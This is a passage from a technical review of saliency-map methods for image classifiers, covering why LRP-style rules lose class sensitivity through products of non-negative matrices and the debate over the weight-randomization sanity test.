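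The LRP maps also ignored the class. Sixt and colleagues used LRP to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph, and scaled both maps from 0 to 1. The sum of the absolute differences between the maps (the L1 norm) was 0.000371. In 2018, Gu and colleagues had attributed this behaviour to the forward masks and pooling switches. Sixt and colleagues rejected that explanation and attributed it to repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries.

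### The z+ rule as a product of matrices

Gu and colleagues studied a version of LRP called the z+ rule, which counts only positive contributions. Suppose a unit has inputs $(2,1,1)$ and weights $(1,1,-1)$, so the contributions are 2, 1 and −1 and the output is 2. If the unit receives a relevance of 2, the z+ rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the relevance in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives $(1.33, 0.67, 0)$.

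For a whole layer, the rule is a matrix multiplication:

$$R^{(l-1)}=Z_l^+R^{(l)},\qquad (Z_l^+)_{ij}=\frac{[x_iw_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [x_kw_{kj}]^+}$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $j$ of the matrix lists the fraction of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to each input, so its entries are nonnegative and add up to one. The rule needs no forward mask because an inactive unit contributes nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance from it.

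Applying the rule from the class scores to the pixels gives

$$R^{(0)}=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_L^+\,R^{(L)}$$

The vector $R^{(L)}$ contains the score of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. The map for a class is therefore its score times one column of the product matrix. If this matrix has rank 1, all its columns are multiples of a single vector, so every class gets the same map after scaling, except that a negative score reverses the sign.

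### The shrinking cone

For example, suppose a network has two units in every layer and the same backward matrix at each step:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing $A$ by 3 would make each column sum to one without changing its direction. Class 1 starts from $(1,0)$ and class 2 from $(0,1)$.

| Layers crossed | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
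| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The starting vectors are at right angles, but after three layers the maps are almost the same. The matrix triples any vector along $(1,1)$ and leaves any vector along $(1,-1)$ unchanged. Class 1 therefore starts as $0.5\,(1,1)+0.5\,(1,-1)$ and ends as $13.5\,(1,1)+0.5\,(1,-1)$, while class 2 ends as $13.5\,(1,1)-0.5\,(1,-1)$. The part that differs between the classes was as large as the part they share at the start, and is a twenty-seventh as large after three layers.

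A matrix with a negative entry can behave differently:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix rotates every vector by 45 degrees and lengthens it, so two vectors at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers. After three layers the maps are $(-2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$. Displaying only absolute values would make them look identical, but the signed maps still differ.

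Sixt and colleagues explain the convergence geometrically. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying this matrix by another non-negative matrix makes each new column a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Each further layer can narrow the cone but never widen it. A negative weight can move a vector outside the cone, as in the rotation.

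Their theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size, $A_1, A_2, A_3,\dots$, that approaches a limit. It assumes that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product then converges to a rank-1 matrix:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}A_i=\bar c\,\gamma^\top$$

Multiplying this matrix by any starting vector $v$ gives $\bar c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, which is the fixed vector $\bar c$ times a single number.

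The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. The cosine of this angle never decreases with each new matrix and can't exceed 1, so it converges. If the limit were below 1, further matrices would keep raising the cosine by at least a fixed factor, so the limit must be 1, except in the cases that the theorem excludes.

Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they have no nonzero entry in the same row, which in a network means that no input contributes positively to both units. Such pairs are unlikely in a wide dense layer, where every unit receives all the inputs, but common in a convolutional layer, where filters at distant positions cover different parts of the image. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to a convolutional layer as a whole. With filters of 1 by 1 pixel, signals at different positions never mix, and the convergence happens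 separately at each position. Larger filters overlap and spread the convergence across the image, though more slowly than a dense layer does.

The theorem also doesn't show how close a 16-layer network comes to the limit. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the shapes of VGG-16's layers. For non-negative matrices, the cosine similarity approached 1 exponentially, even when half the entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical up to floating-point precision.

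### Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation backpropagation

Deep Taylor decomposition reaches the z+ rule from a different starting point. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) compares the input with a root point, a similar input for which the function's output is zero. For an image of a building, a good root point would be the same scene without the building. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root point then divides the output among the input variables. Because a suitable root point is hard to find for a whole network, the method does this layer by layer.

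For the unit with inputs $(2,1,1)$ and weights $(1,1,-1)$, shrinking the inputs with positive weights by the same factor until the output is zero gives the root point $(0.67,0.33,1)$. Subtracting this point from the original input and multiplying by the weights gives $(1.33,0.67,0)$, the same result as the z+ rule. Pixels can be negative after preprocessing, so deep Taylor decomposition uses other rules for the first layer, but these also have non-negative matrices. The theorem therefore applies to the entire backward pass.

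Supporters of LRP had cited this theory as a reason to trust the maps. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined whether it justifies them. For a ReLU network, the expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. They proved that if the root points stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the root points move with the input, one can choose them to justify any map.

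They also computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with random weights. For every rule they tried, some root points fell outside the input's linear region. A small untrained network can't show how often this happens in practice, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee the assumption that root points lie within that region.

Excitation backpropagation also uses the z+ rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes it as a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. A walk starts at the class unit and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share of the positive contributions. A pixel's brightness is the probability that the walk ends there. Rank-1 convergence means that, after enough steps, this probability no longer depends on the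 class unit where the walk started.

### Other settings of LRP

LRP has several rules that keep some of the negative contributions. The αβ rule treats the two signs separately:

$$R^{(l-1)}=\big(\alpha Z_l^+-\beta Z_l^-\big)R^{(l)},\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

The matrix $Z_l^-$ contains each input's share of the negative contributions. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, this is the z+ rule. The γ rule keeps all the weights but multiplies the positive ones by $1+\gamma$. Under these rules, the relevance of 2 in the example is divided as follows:

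| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| γ = 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| z+ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | −2 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 6.67 | 3.33 | −8 |

Each row adds up to 2. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) calls a method relevance-conserving if every column of its backward matrix adds up to one, which keeps the total fixed. This is not enough to preserve the class, because the z+ rule has the same property and still loses it.

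Sixt and colleagues found that LRP still converges with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the most common setting with a negative part. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, the convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. They didn't test the γ rule, but it approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows, so a large $\gamma$ should cause the same problem.

The basic LRP rule does not converge. For a network of ReLUs, max-pooling and linear layers it equals gradient times input, so Sixt and colleagues class it as a gradient method. It also inherits the gradient's instability. When Gibaru and Nyiri (2026, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to inputs of VGG-16, the basic LRP map changed by 1.5%, while the maps from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06%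 to 0.11%. The z+ rule, which some users prefer for its stable, tidy maps, discards the class most quickly.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT explains why the output for an input differs from the output for a reference input, such as an all-black image. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* defines a multiplier for each connection, which is the input's contribution to the change in the output, divided by the change in the input. Multipliers follow a chain rule, as derivatives do, so one backward pass is enough to calculate them.

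Multipliers can be nonzero where the gradient is zero. At $(1,1)$, the score $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ is 1 and its gradient is zero, because the ReLU is inactive. Compared with the reference $(0,0)$, the ReLU's input has fallen from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input's multiplier is also 0.5. Each input has changed by 1 and therefore contributes 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the full change of 1 in the score.

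DeepLIFT carries positive and negative relevance separately. Sixt and colleagues write the step for positive relevance through a linear layer as

$$r_l^{+}=M_{>0}\odot\big(W^{+\top}r_{l+1}^{+}+W^{-\top}r_{l+1}^{-}\big)$$

The matrix $W^+$ contains the positive weights, $W^-$ contains the negative weights, and $M_{>0}$ keeps the units whose value is above the reference. Negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight, so positive and negative relevance mix at every layer. According to Sixt and colleagues, this mixing is why DeepLIFT does not converge.

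To test this, they removed the mixing by passing positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights, so that each had its own chain of matrices. The matrices in the positive chain are non-negative, and so are those in the negative chain once they are multiplied in pairs, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The altered method converged, as the theorem predicts. Because it still uses the reference input and separates the signs, this is good evidence that the mixing had prevented convergence.

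The rotation matrix $B$ shows the effect of removing the negative weights. Setting its negative entry to zero leaves a matrix with the columns $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The cosine similarity between the columns is 0.71 for this matrix, 0.89 for its square and 0.95 for its cube, while the columns of $B$ and its powers stay at right angles.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

PatternNet keeps negative values in its backward pass, so the theorem does not apply to it. Sixt and colleagues found a different reason for its convergence in Haufe's formula, which multiplies a unit's weight vector by the covariance matrix of its inputs and rescales the result. The multiplication pulls the vector towards the direction in which the data vary most. For example, suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 9 and 1, and two units have the weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The weight vectors are at right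 angles, but the patterns are $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.9,-0.1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.976. Computing a pattern is one step of power iteration, a standard method that repeats this multiplication to find the direction of largest variance.

Sixt and colleagues checked this on VGG-16 using singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For almost all the pattern matrices, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest. The ratio for the example matrix $A$ is only 3, yet three layers brought the cosine similarity to 0.997. Convergence is faster with a ratio of 6, unless the preferred directions of successive layers are at right angles.

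The derivation from power iteration takes the average output only over inputs that activate the unit. Kindermans and colleagues instead subtract a term that uses the average output over all inputs, which adds to each pattern a component along the average activating input. Above the first layer, the inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the average activating inputs of different units tend to point in similar directions. The added component therefore probably makes the patterns in these layers more alike.

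Sixt and colleagues suggest that convergence may be desirable for PatternNet, which is meant to recover the signal, because the signal could have a single direction. This is a reasonable defence of PatternNet as a signal detector, but if its map can have only one direction, the map is the same for every class score.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf could not prove that PatternAttribution converges. The method multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern, and the known theorems about such entry-by-entry products were too weak, so they relied on the singular values of the VGG-16 matrices instead. The largest singular value stood out considerably more for the products than for the plain weights. They also measured how well the preferred directions of neighbouring layers line up. Combining neighbouring layers increased the ratio of the first two singular values in some cases for PatternAttribution,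 but reduced it for the plain weights. They acknowledge that they had only one set of patterns to examine.

When they randomized the last layer of VGG-16, the PatternAttribution map reversed its sign but otherwise stayed the same. Matrices with negative entries can produce exactly this effect. The columns of

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

become $(14,-13)$ and $(-13,14)$ after three layers, with a cosine similarity of −0.997. The two maps are almost exact negatives of each other, and after taking absolute values they are almost identical. So negative entries alone do not prevent convergence.

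### Guided backpropagation and RectGrad

The theorem does not explain guided backpropagation or DeconvNet either, because their backward ReLU is not linear. The methods above are linear in the backward signal, so the map for the sum of two scores is the sum of their maps. In the earlier network with five hidden units, guided backpropagation gave $(1,1)$ for class A and $(2,2)$ for class B. For the sum of the two scores, the backward signals at the five units are $(0,-1,0,1,2)$. Only the fourth unit is active and has a positive signal, so the map is $(0,1)$ instead of $(3,3)$. No single matrix can produce all three maps.

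Guided backpropagation loses the class because it adds up many active filters with positive weights, which approximately redraws the image. Sixt and colleagues call this a different kind of failure and say that their results agree with the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues later grouped guided backpropagation, RectGrad, deep Taylor decomposition and the z+ rule together because all four remove negative signals during the backward pass, and argued that this aligns the map with the input. For the z+ rule, the two accounts are compatible. Rank-1 convergence means that every class ends in the same direction but doesn't determine what that direction looks like, and the work on alignment suggests that it resembles the input image.

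RectGrad sets a stricter condition at each ReLU. If $a$ is the unit's output in the forward pass and $R$ is the backward signal, the method passes down

$$T=\mathbb{1}[\,aR>\tau\,]\;R$$

A unit must therefore be active, and the product of its output and signal must be large enough. Kim and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ separately in each layer, usually so that only the top 2% of units pass. They also multiply the final map by the input. With $\tau=0$, the condition requires both $a$ and $R$ to be positive, which is the rule of guided backpropagation. Replacing $a$ with $a+\epsilon$ for a tiny positive $\epsilon$ also lets positive signals through inactive units, which is the DeconvNet rule. Kim and colleagues proved that RectGrad then gives the same maps as those methods, once the maps from those methods are multiplied by the input and negative values are removed.

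Kim and colleagues also claimed that RectGrad avoids the class insensitivity of both older methods. They argued that the analysis by Nie and colleagues does not cover it, because the product $aR$ does not follow a normal distribution and the threshold varies between layers. But a method that violates a theorem's assumptions can still behave as the theorem describes. They also tested RectGrad on photographs altered to make the network change its prediction. The RectGrad maps often changed greatly. When they hardly changed, the other methods' maps hardly changed either, so Kim and colleagues concluded that RectGrad was at least as class-sensitive as the rest.

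Like the panda experiment by Nie and colleagues, this one has no control with a random alteration. A map built from only 2% of the units in each layer may also change visibly when the ranking of those units shifts slightly. Sixt and colleagues tested RectGrad more directly, with the recommended threshold, by randomizing the network's later layers, and found that its maps did not depend on those layers.

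### Three experiments

Sixt and colleagues used a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. They computed all results on 200 validation images.

The first experiment used SSIM to compare each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. The converging methods scored very close to 1 on VGG-16, so their two maps were nearly identical. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Noise also lowers SSIM, so these scores do not prove that their maps explain the class correctly, but a score near 1 is clear evidence that a map ignores the class.

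The second experiment repeated Adebayo and colleagues' test, which randomizes the layers cumulatively from the last one backward. Randomization sometimes changes the sign of the class score, which inverts the whole map under the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher SSIM. The methods split into the same two groups, on ResNet-50 as well. For the converging methods, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were randomized.

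While repeating the cascade, they confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the randomization reached the early layers. This probably explains why Adebayo and colleagues disagreed with Nie and colleagues about whether the maps change at all. The finding that guided backpropagation ignores the later layers does not depend on the bug.

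The third experiment, cosine similarity convergence, keeps the network's weights and randomizes the backward signal. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagated both towards the pixels, and measured the cosine similarity of the results in every layer. In the example with the matrix $A$, the similarities are 0.8, 0.976 and 0.997. The test isolates the effect of the backward rule because the activations of the trained network stay the same. It also shows in which layers a method loses the information. Sixt and colleagues used five random vectors per image, which gave them 1,000 paths for each method.

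All the methods except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, though LRP with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+ rule, PatternNet and the altered version of DeepLIFT converged fastest. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially. Even in the small CIFAR-10 network, the median similarity for the z+ rule was above 0.999999, so the problem doesn't require a very deep network.

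*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) represents LRP as a probability distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between the distributions before and after randomization. This distance separated trained from randomized networks even when their maps looked alike. The backward calculation therefore changes with the weights, but adding up the paths that end at each pixel removes much of the change. A developer could use the distance to compare networks, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the map.

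Sixt and colleagues also considered why so few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so it is easy to blame a strange one on the network. Most images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet also contain only one kind of object, which hides the problem. They added that the problem may not matter much for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features can be enough and the scan contains no evidence for a competing class.

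### Changing only the last layers

Some researchers had already restored LRP's sensitivity to the class by changing the rule near the output. Contrastive LRP subtracts a second map, and a contrastive version of Excitation backpropagation introduces negative values in the last dense layer. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that contrastive Excitation backpropagation produces maps that are more sensitive to the class, but neither change affects the matrices in the layers below. If a network has more dense layers below the changed one, they expect the maps to lose this sensitivity again.

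Composite LRP uses the basic rule in the dense layers and the z+ rule or another αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Randomizing the later layers of VGG-16 changes its maps, but Sixt and colleagues found that this mostly makes regions of the map brighter or darker without changing the detail inside them. The basic rule preserves class information through the dense layers, so the amount of relevance at each position in the last convolutional layer can depend on the class. From there down, the αβ rule fixes the pattern within each region regardless of class.

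In Sixt and Landgraf's example, the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, so changing the class can only rescale the map on an 8 by 8 grid. The fine detail in composite LRP maps therefore does not depend on the class, a weakness that Guided Grad-CAM shares.

The repair works less well on ResNet-50, where Sixt and colleagues found that composite LRP still converged across the whole image. This network averages each feature map over all positions before its single dense layer, so the backward gradient is the same at every position of the last convolutional layer. That layer has only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters can connect almost all of them.

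## The dispute over the randomization test (2018–2025)

Adebayo and colleagues had judged a saliency map inadequate for debugging a model if it barely changes when the model's weights are randomized, and Sixt and colleagues extended the warning to most of the LRP family. Their critics agreed that an explanation should depend on the weights. But they doubted that a map that hardly changes always comes from a method that ignores the weights, or that a map that changes a lot always comes from a good method.

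### Signs and black pixels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) first reported their results in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They found that networks with random weights produced explanations much like those of trained networks, and suspected that low-level features, shaped by the architecture, dominated the maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about*, whose full title also includes that of the workshop paper. Theirs was the earliest objection, and it concerned how researchers prepare maps before comparing them.

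Integrated gradients usually starts from a black image, which gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero in any network. Suppose a picture has ten pixels, eight of them black, and two networks rank the other two in opposite order. The rank correlation of the absolute scores is −1 over those two pixels but 0.98 over all ten, because the eight shared zeros count as agreement.

About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Sundararajan and Taly compared pairs of random positive vectors as long as an MNIST image and found a correlation above 0.8 even when only half of the positions were zero in both. They then repeated the cascading randomization on 50 MNIST images, leaving out the black pixels. The correlation fell sharply once the output layer was randomized and levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the multiplication by the input, since multiplying the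 same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave products with an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

With separate colours for positive and negative values, the pictures also changed as the randomization went on. Parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative.

Adebayo and colleagues addressed these points in their full study, which reports rank correlations with and without signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* later confirmed the effect of the multiplication and found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text. So little remains in dispute about integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly wrote that they had shown only that the workshop paper did not prove the explanations untrustworthy, not that the explanations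 were trustworthy.

Their objection does not help guided backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input. In the five-unit network, its maps for the two classes were $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, and keeping the signs does not separate them.

Binder and colleagues raised a related problem with dividing each map by its largest value. One extreme pixel then sets the brightness of all the others, and extreme values vary greatly from map to map. They instead divided each map by the square root of its average squared value, which keeps zero at zero and gives every map the same typical magnitude. Guided backpropagation still did worse in the cascade than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

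### Images in which the right map is known

Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), objected to the images used in the test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network marks the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, because nothing else in the picture could activate its units. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method is faithful to both networks. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, may have the same effect.

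They put this in the language of causal inference, where a confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researcher uses to draw maps. To isolate the effect of the network, one has to compare maps task by task and average over the tasks that could have produced the image:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

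Here $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues included only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks designed so that a trained network has to use a different part of the image than a random one does.

| Images | What the network had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | Whether the digit is complete | Perfect |
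| MNIST digits with an added rectangle, an added empty circle or nothing | Which shape is present, or, for a second network, which digit | 0.99 each |
| Two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon | The class of the photograph that belongs to a chosen group of five classes | About 0.77 |

For the last task, they took ten classes from TinyImageNet, a set of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Five classes could be the answer (acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream and gondola), and the other five never were (wok, cauliflower, space heater, payphone and baboon). They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet until it could classify the relevant photograph.

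The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both did well. On the digits with shapes, each method marked the shape for the network that had learned shapes and the digit for the network that had learned digits. On the pairs, each marked only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both halves for the original ResNet-18 and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient over guided backpropagation.

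This is good evidence that guided backpropagation maps can change with training, but weak evidence of class sensitivity, because the experiments change the network and never compare two class scores in one network. Baboons were irrelevant to every answer, so fine-tuning could train the convolutional layers to stop responding to them. Nie and colleagues had shown that guided backpropagation leaves out patches that trained filters do not respond to, and that alone would produce the espresso result.

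For example, suppose the fine-tuned network has one active unit over the espresso and none over the baboon. If this unit contributes to the "espresso" score with weight 2 and to the "banana" score with weight 0.5, guided backpropagation gives $(2,0)$ for "espresso" and $(0.5,0)$ for "banana". Both become $(1,0)$ after scaling. The map for "banana" then marks the espresso, but the method still passes the test because a random network would have given $(1,1)$. Comparing the maps for "espresso" and "banana" on a picture containing both objects would have tested whether the maps depend on the class, but Yona and Greenfeld's pairs always contain only one object that could be the answer.

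Their objection also concerns the fully random network more than the first steps of the cascade. When only the last layer is random, the convolutional layers keep what they have learned, so untrained layers that happen to respond to the right object can't be the explanation. Yona and Greenfeld defend guided backpropagation only to a limited extent. They write that the condition behind the test, if applied carefully, may be too weak to tell existing methods apart.

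### The conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Most of the six researchers, including Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, had co-written the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, so they were defending their own method, but their arguments can be checked independently.

They ran both tests on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images with three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For the occlusion test they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy and recorded the softmax probability. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in this test. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation did worse than those three gradient methods. They published both results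 only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. On photographs with one main object, a map that ignores the class can still score well on an occlusion test, but it scores badly on the randomization test. Binder and colleagues did not repeat the occlusion test with a second class, which would have shown whether the high-scoring maps were specific to the class being explained.

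Binder and colleagues had two explanations of their own. The first is that noise makes maps score as less similar on every common measure. They proved this for SSIM, the rank correlation and the squared difference between scaled maps, assuming the maps are not negatively correlated. For example, if two uncorrelated maps each have a mean of zero and an average squared value of 1, their average squared difference is $1+1=2$. In the cascade, the plain gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2. Binder and colleagues found this suspicious, because a method that returned fresh random numbers each time would score the same.

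An accurate method that explains two unrelated functions would also be expected to score near 2, so the score doesn't distinguish the two cases, as Binder and colleagues say. Their argument weakens the evidence for the plain gradient. It doesn't defend guided backpropagation, which is criticised for producing maps that are too similar, because noise can only make maps look more different.

### What randomizing from the top leaves in place

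Their other explanation concerns the cascade itself. It starts at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write the partly random network as

$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the upper part with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it. An accurate explanation has to give that pixel a value near zero both before and after the randomization, so the two maps must have something in common. A method could only score better by adding noise.

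They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the first twelve layers and randomizing the rest five times. The LRP maps for a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church kept much of their structure. The outlines of the fish and the ball stayed relevant, and the lake surface and the grass stayed irrelevant. Smooth surfaces such as the lake were already unimportant when they left out the randomized layers and explained the total activation of the twelfth layer.

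A theorem extends the argument to pixels that do matter. Suppose a unit with random normal weights receives a set $X_L$ of large inputs and a set $X_S$ of small ones, and every large input is at least $K$ times as big as every small one. If the large inputs together raise the unit's sum, the probability that the small ones raise it at least as much is at most

$$P=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

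With 10 large inputs, 40 small ones and $K=5$, this probability is about 12%. So the regions that strongly activate the trained layers will usually still dominate the output after the layers above them are randomized. Binder and colleagues estimated such probabilities from the activations of their three networks and found them low. The theorem covers a single unit, and for whole networks they rely on its agreement with the pictures.

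The theorem implies that size is preserved, but it doesn't determine the sign. Random weights are as likely to turn a large input into a large negative contribution as a large positive one, so the values in a signed map should often change sign where a map of absolute values stays the same. Binder and colleagues agree that the problem is worst for absolute values. Guided backpropagation can't benefit from this distinction, because it removes negative signals during the backward pass.

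The argument is clearest for networks with skip connections. In a ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer at a time and compared the 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated because the skip connection carried the old signal past the random layer. Near the input, the network behaves roughly like a sum of two functions, one that depends on the random weights and one that does not. An accurate map should therefore change only a little, as the LRP map did. This is a sound objection to tests that randomize a single layer inside such a network. It does not apply to the first step of the cascade, which replaces the weights that produce the class scores, because no path bypasses those weights.

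These arguments show that some similarity after randomization is legitimate, but not how much. Sixt and colleagues had found that the converging methods give nearly identical maps for two classes even in an unchanged VGG-16. The preserved activations partly explain that result but don't justify it. The strong activations in the lower layers are the same whichever class is being explained, so if they determine where a map is bright, the maps for "cat" and "dog" will be bright in the same places.

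In the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score can support a yes-or-no finding that randomization has an effect, but that researchers should not use it to rank methods. They do not claim that saliency methods may ignore the weights. They also question the purpose of the test, since nobody deploys a network with random upper layers. That is a fair question, but it does not apply to changing the class, which users of these maps do routinely.

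### Repaired tests

Weber and Lapuschkin, two of the six, joined a group that tried to repair the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two variants. The smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, so that methods with grainy maps lose their advantage. It also randomizes the layers from the input upwards, which destroys the trained activations at once.

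The efficient version drops the comparison of two maps. It measures how disordered a map is before and after randomizing the whole network. To do this it sorts the map's values into bins and computes the entropy $\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the random network. If 70% of the original map's pixels fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If the random network's pixels are spread evenly over the bins, its map has an entropy of 1.39, and the score is 0.47. The reasoning is that a random network contains less information for a map to show, so a method that depends on the weights should have a positive score.

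Hedström and colleagues tried the smooth version of the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet. Averaging made the gradient methods look clearly less sensitive but barely affected guided backpropagation and the z+ rule. This fits an observation by Mucsányi and colleagues that, in the original pictures, the SmoothGrad map of a randomized network still resembled the output of a noisy edge detector. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for a modest part of the difference that Adebayo and colleagues had found.

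In the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on all tasks, and none came close to the entropy of a purely random map. In some settings, LRP's ε rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random numbers.

The reversal may have a simple cause. A plain gradient map is noisy before randomization, so its entropy has little room to rise. Nie and colleagues had shown that guided backpropagation draws outlines on an empty background for a trained network and something closer to the full photograph for a random one. The photograph fills more bins than the outlines, so the score rises. A method could thus score well by reproducing the input more completely once the network is random. Randomizing from the input upwards creates a similar bias, because guided backpropagation depends most on the first layers, which become random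 first. Both variants omit the one step of the cascade that resembles a change of class, in which only the output layer is random.

To find out whether the repairs are more reliable, Hedström and colleagues disturbed the inputs and the weights slightly or severely and checked whether the scores and rankings stayed stable or reacted as they should. They combined the results into a number between 0 and 1 for each of 16 combinations of network, data and methods. The original test never came first, but the differences were often small. For the set of guided backpropagation and four other methods on VGG-16, the efficient version scored 0.610, the smooth version 0.613 and the original 0.597, each with an uncertainty of about 0.04. In half of the 16 cases, the original beat one of the two repairs.

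Hedström and colleagues found that the explanations from every method they tested changed to some degree under randomization, so they count all the methods as passing the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues had recommended. Because all of them pass, the test can't help anyone choose between them.

### Maps as a record of the input

Zheng and colleagues defend the maps in a different way. In their preprint of March 2025 they give up the idea that guided backpropagation, RectGrad, deep Taylor decomposition and the z+ rule assign importance scores to pixels. In their view, the maps show the input information that the network uses. They measure this by input alignment, the cosine similarity between a map $R$ and the image $x$:

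$$\alpha(R,x)=\frac{\langle R,x\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

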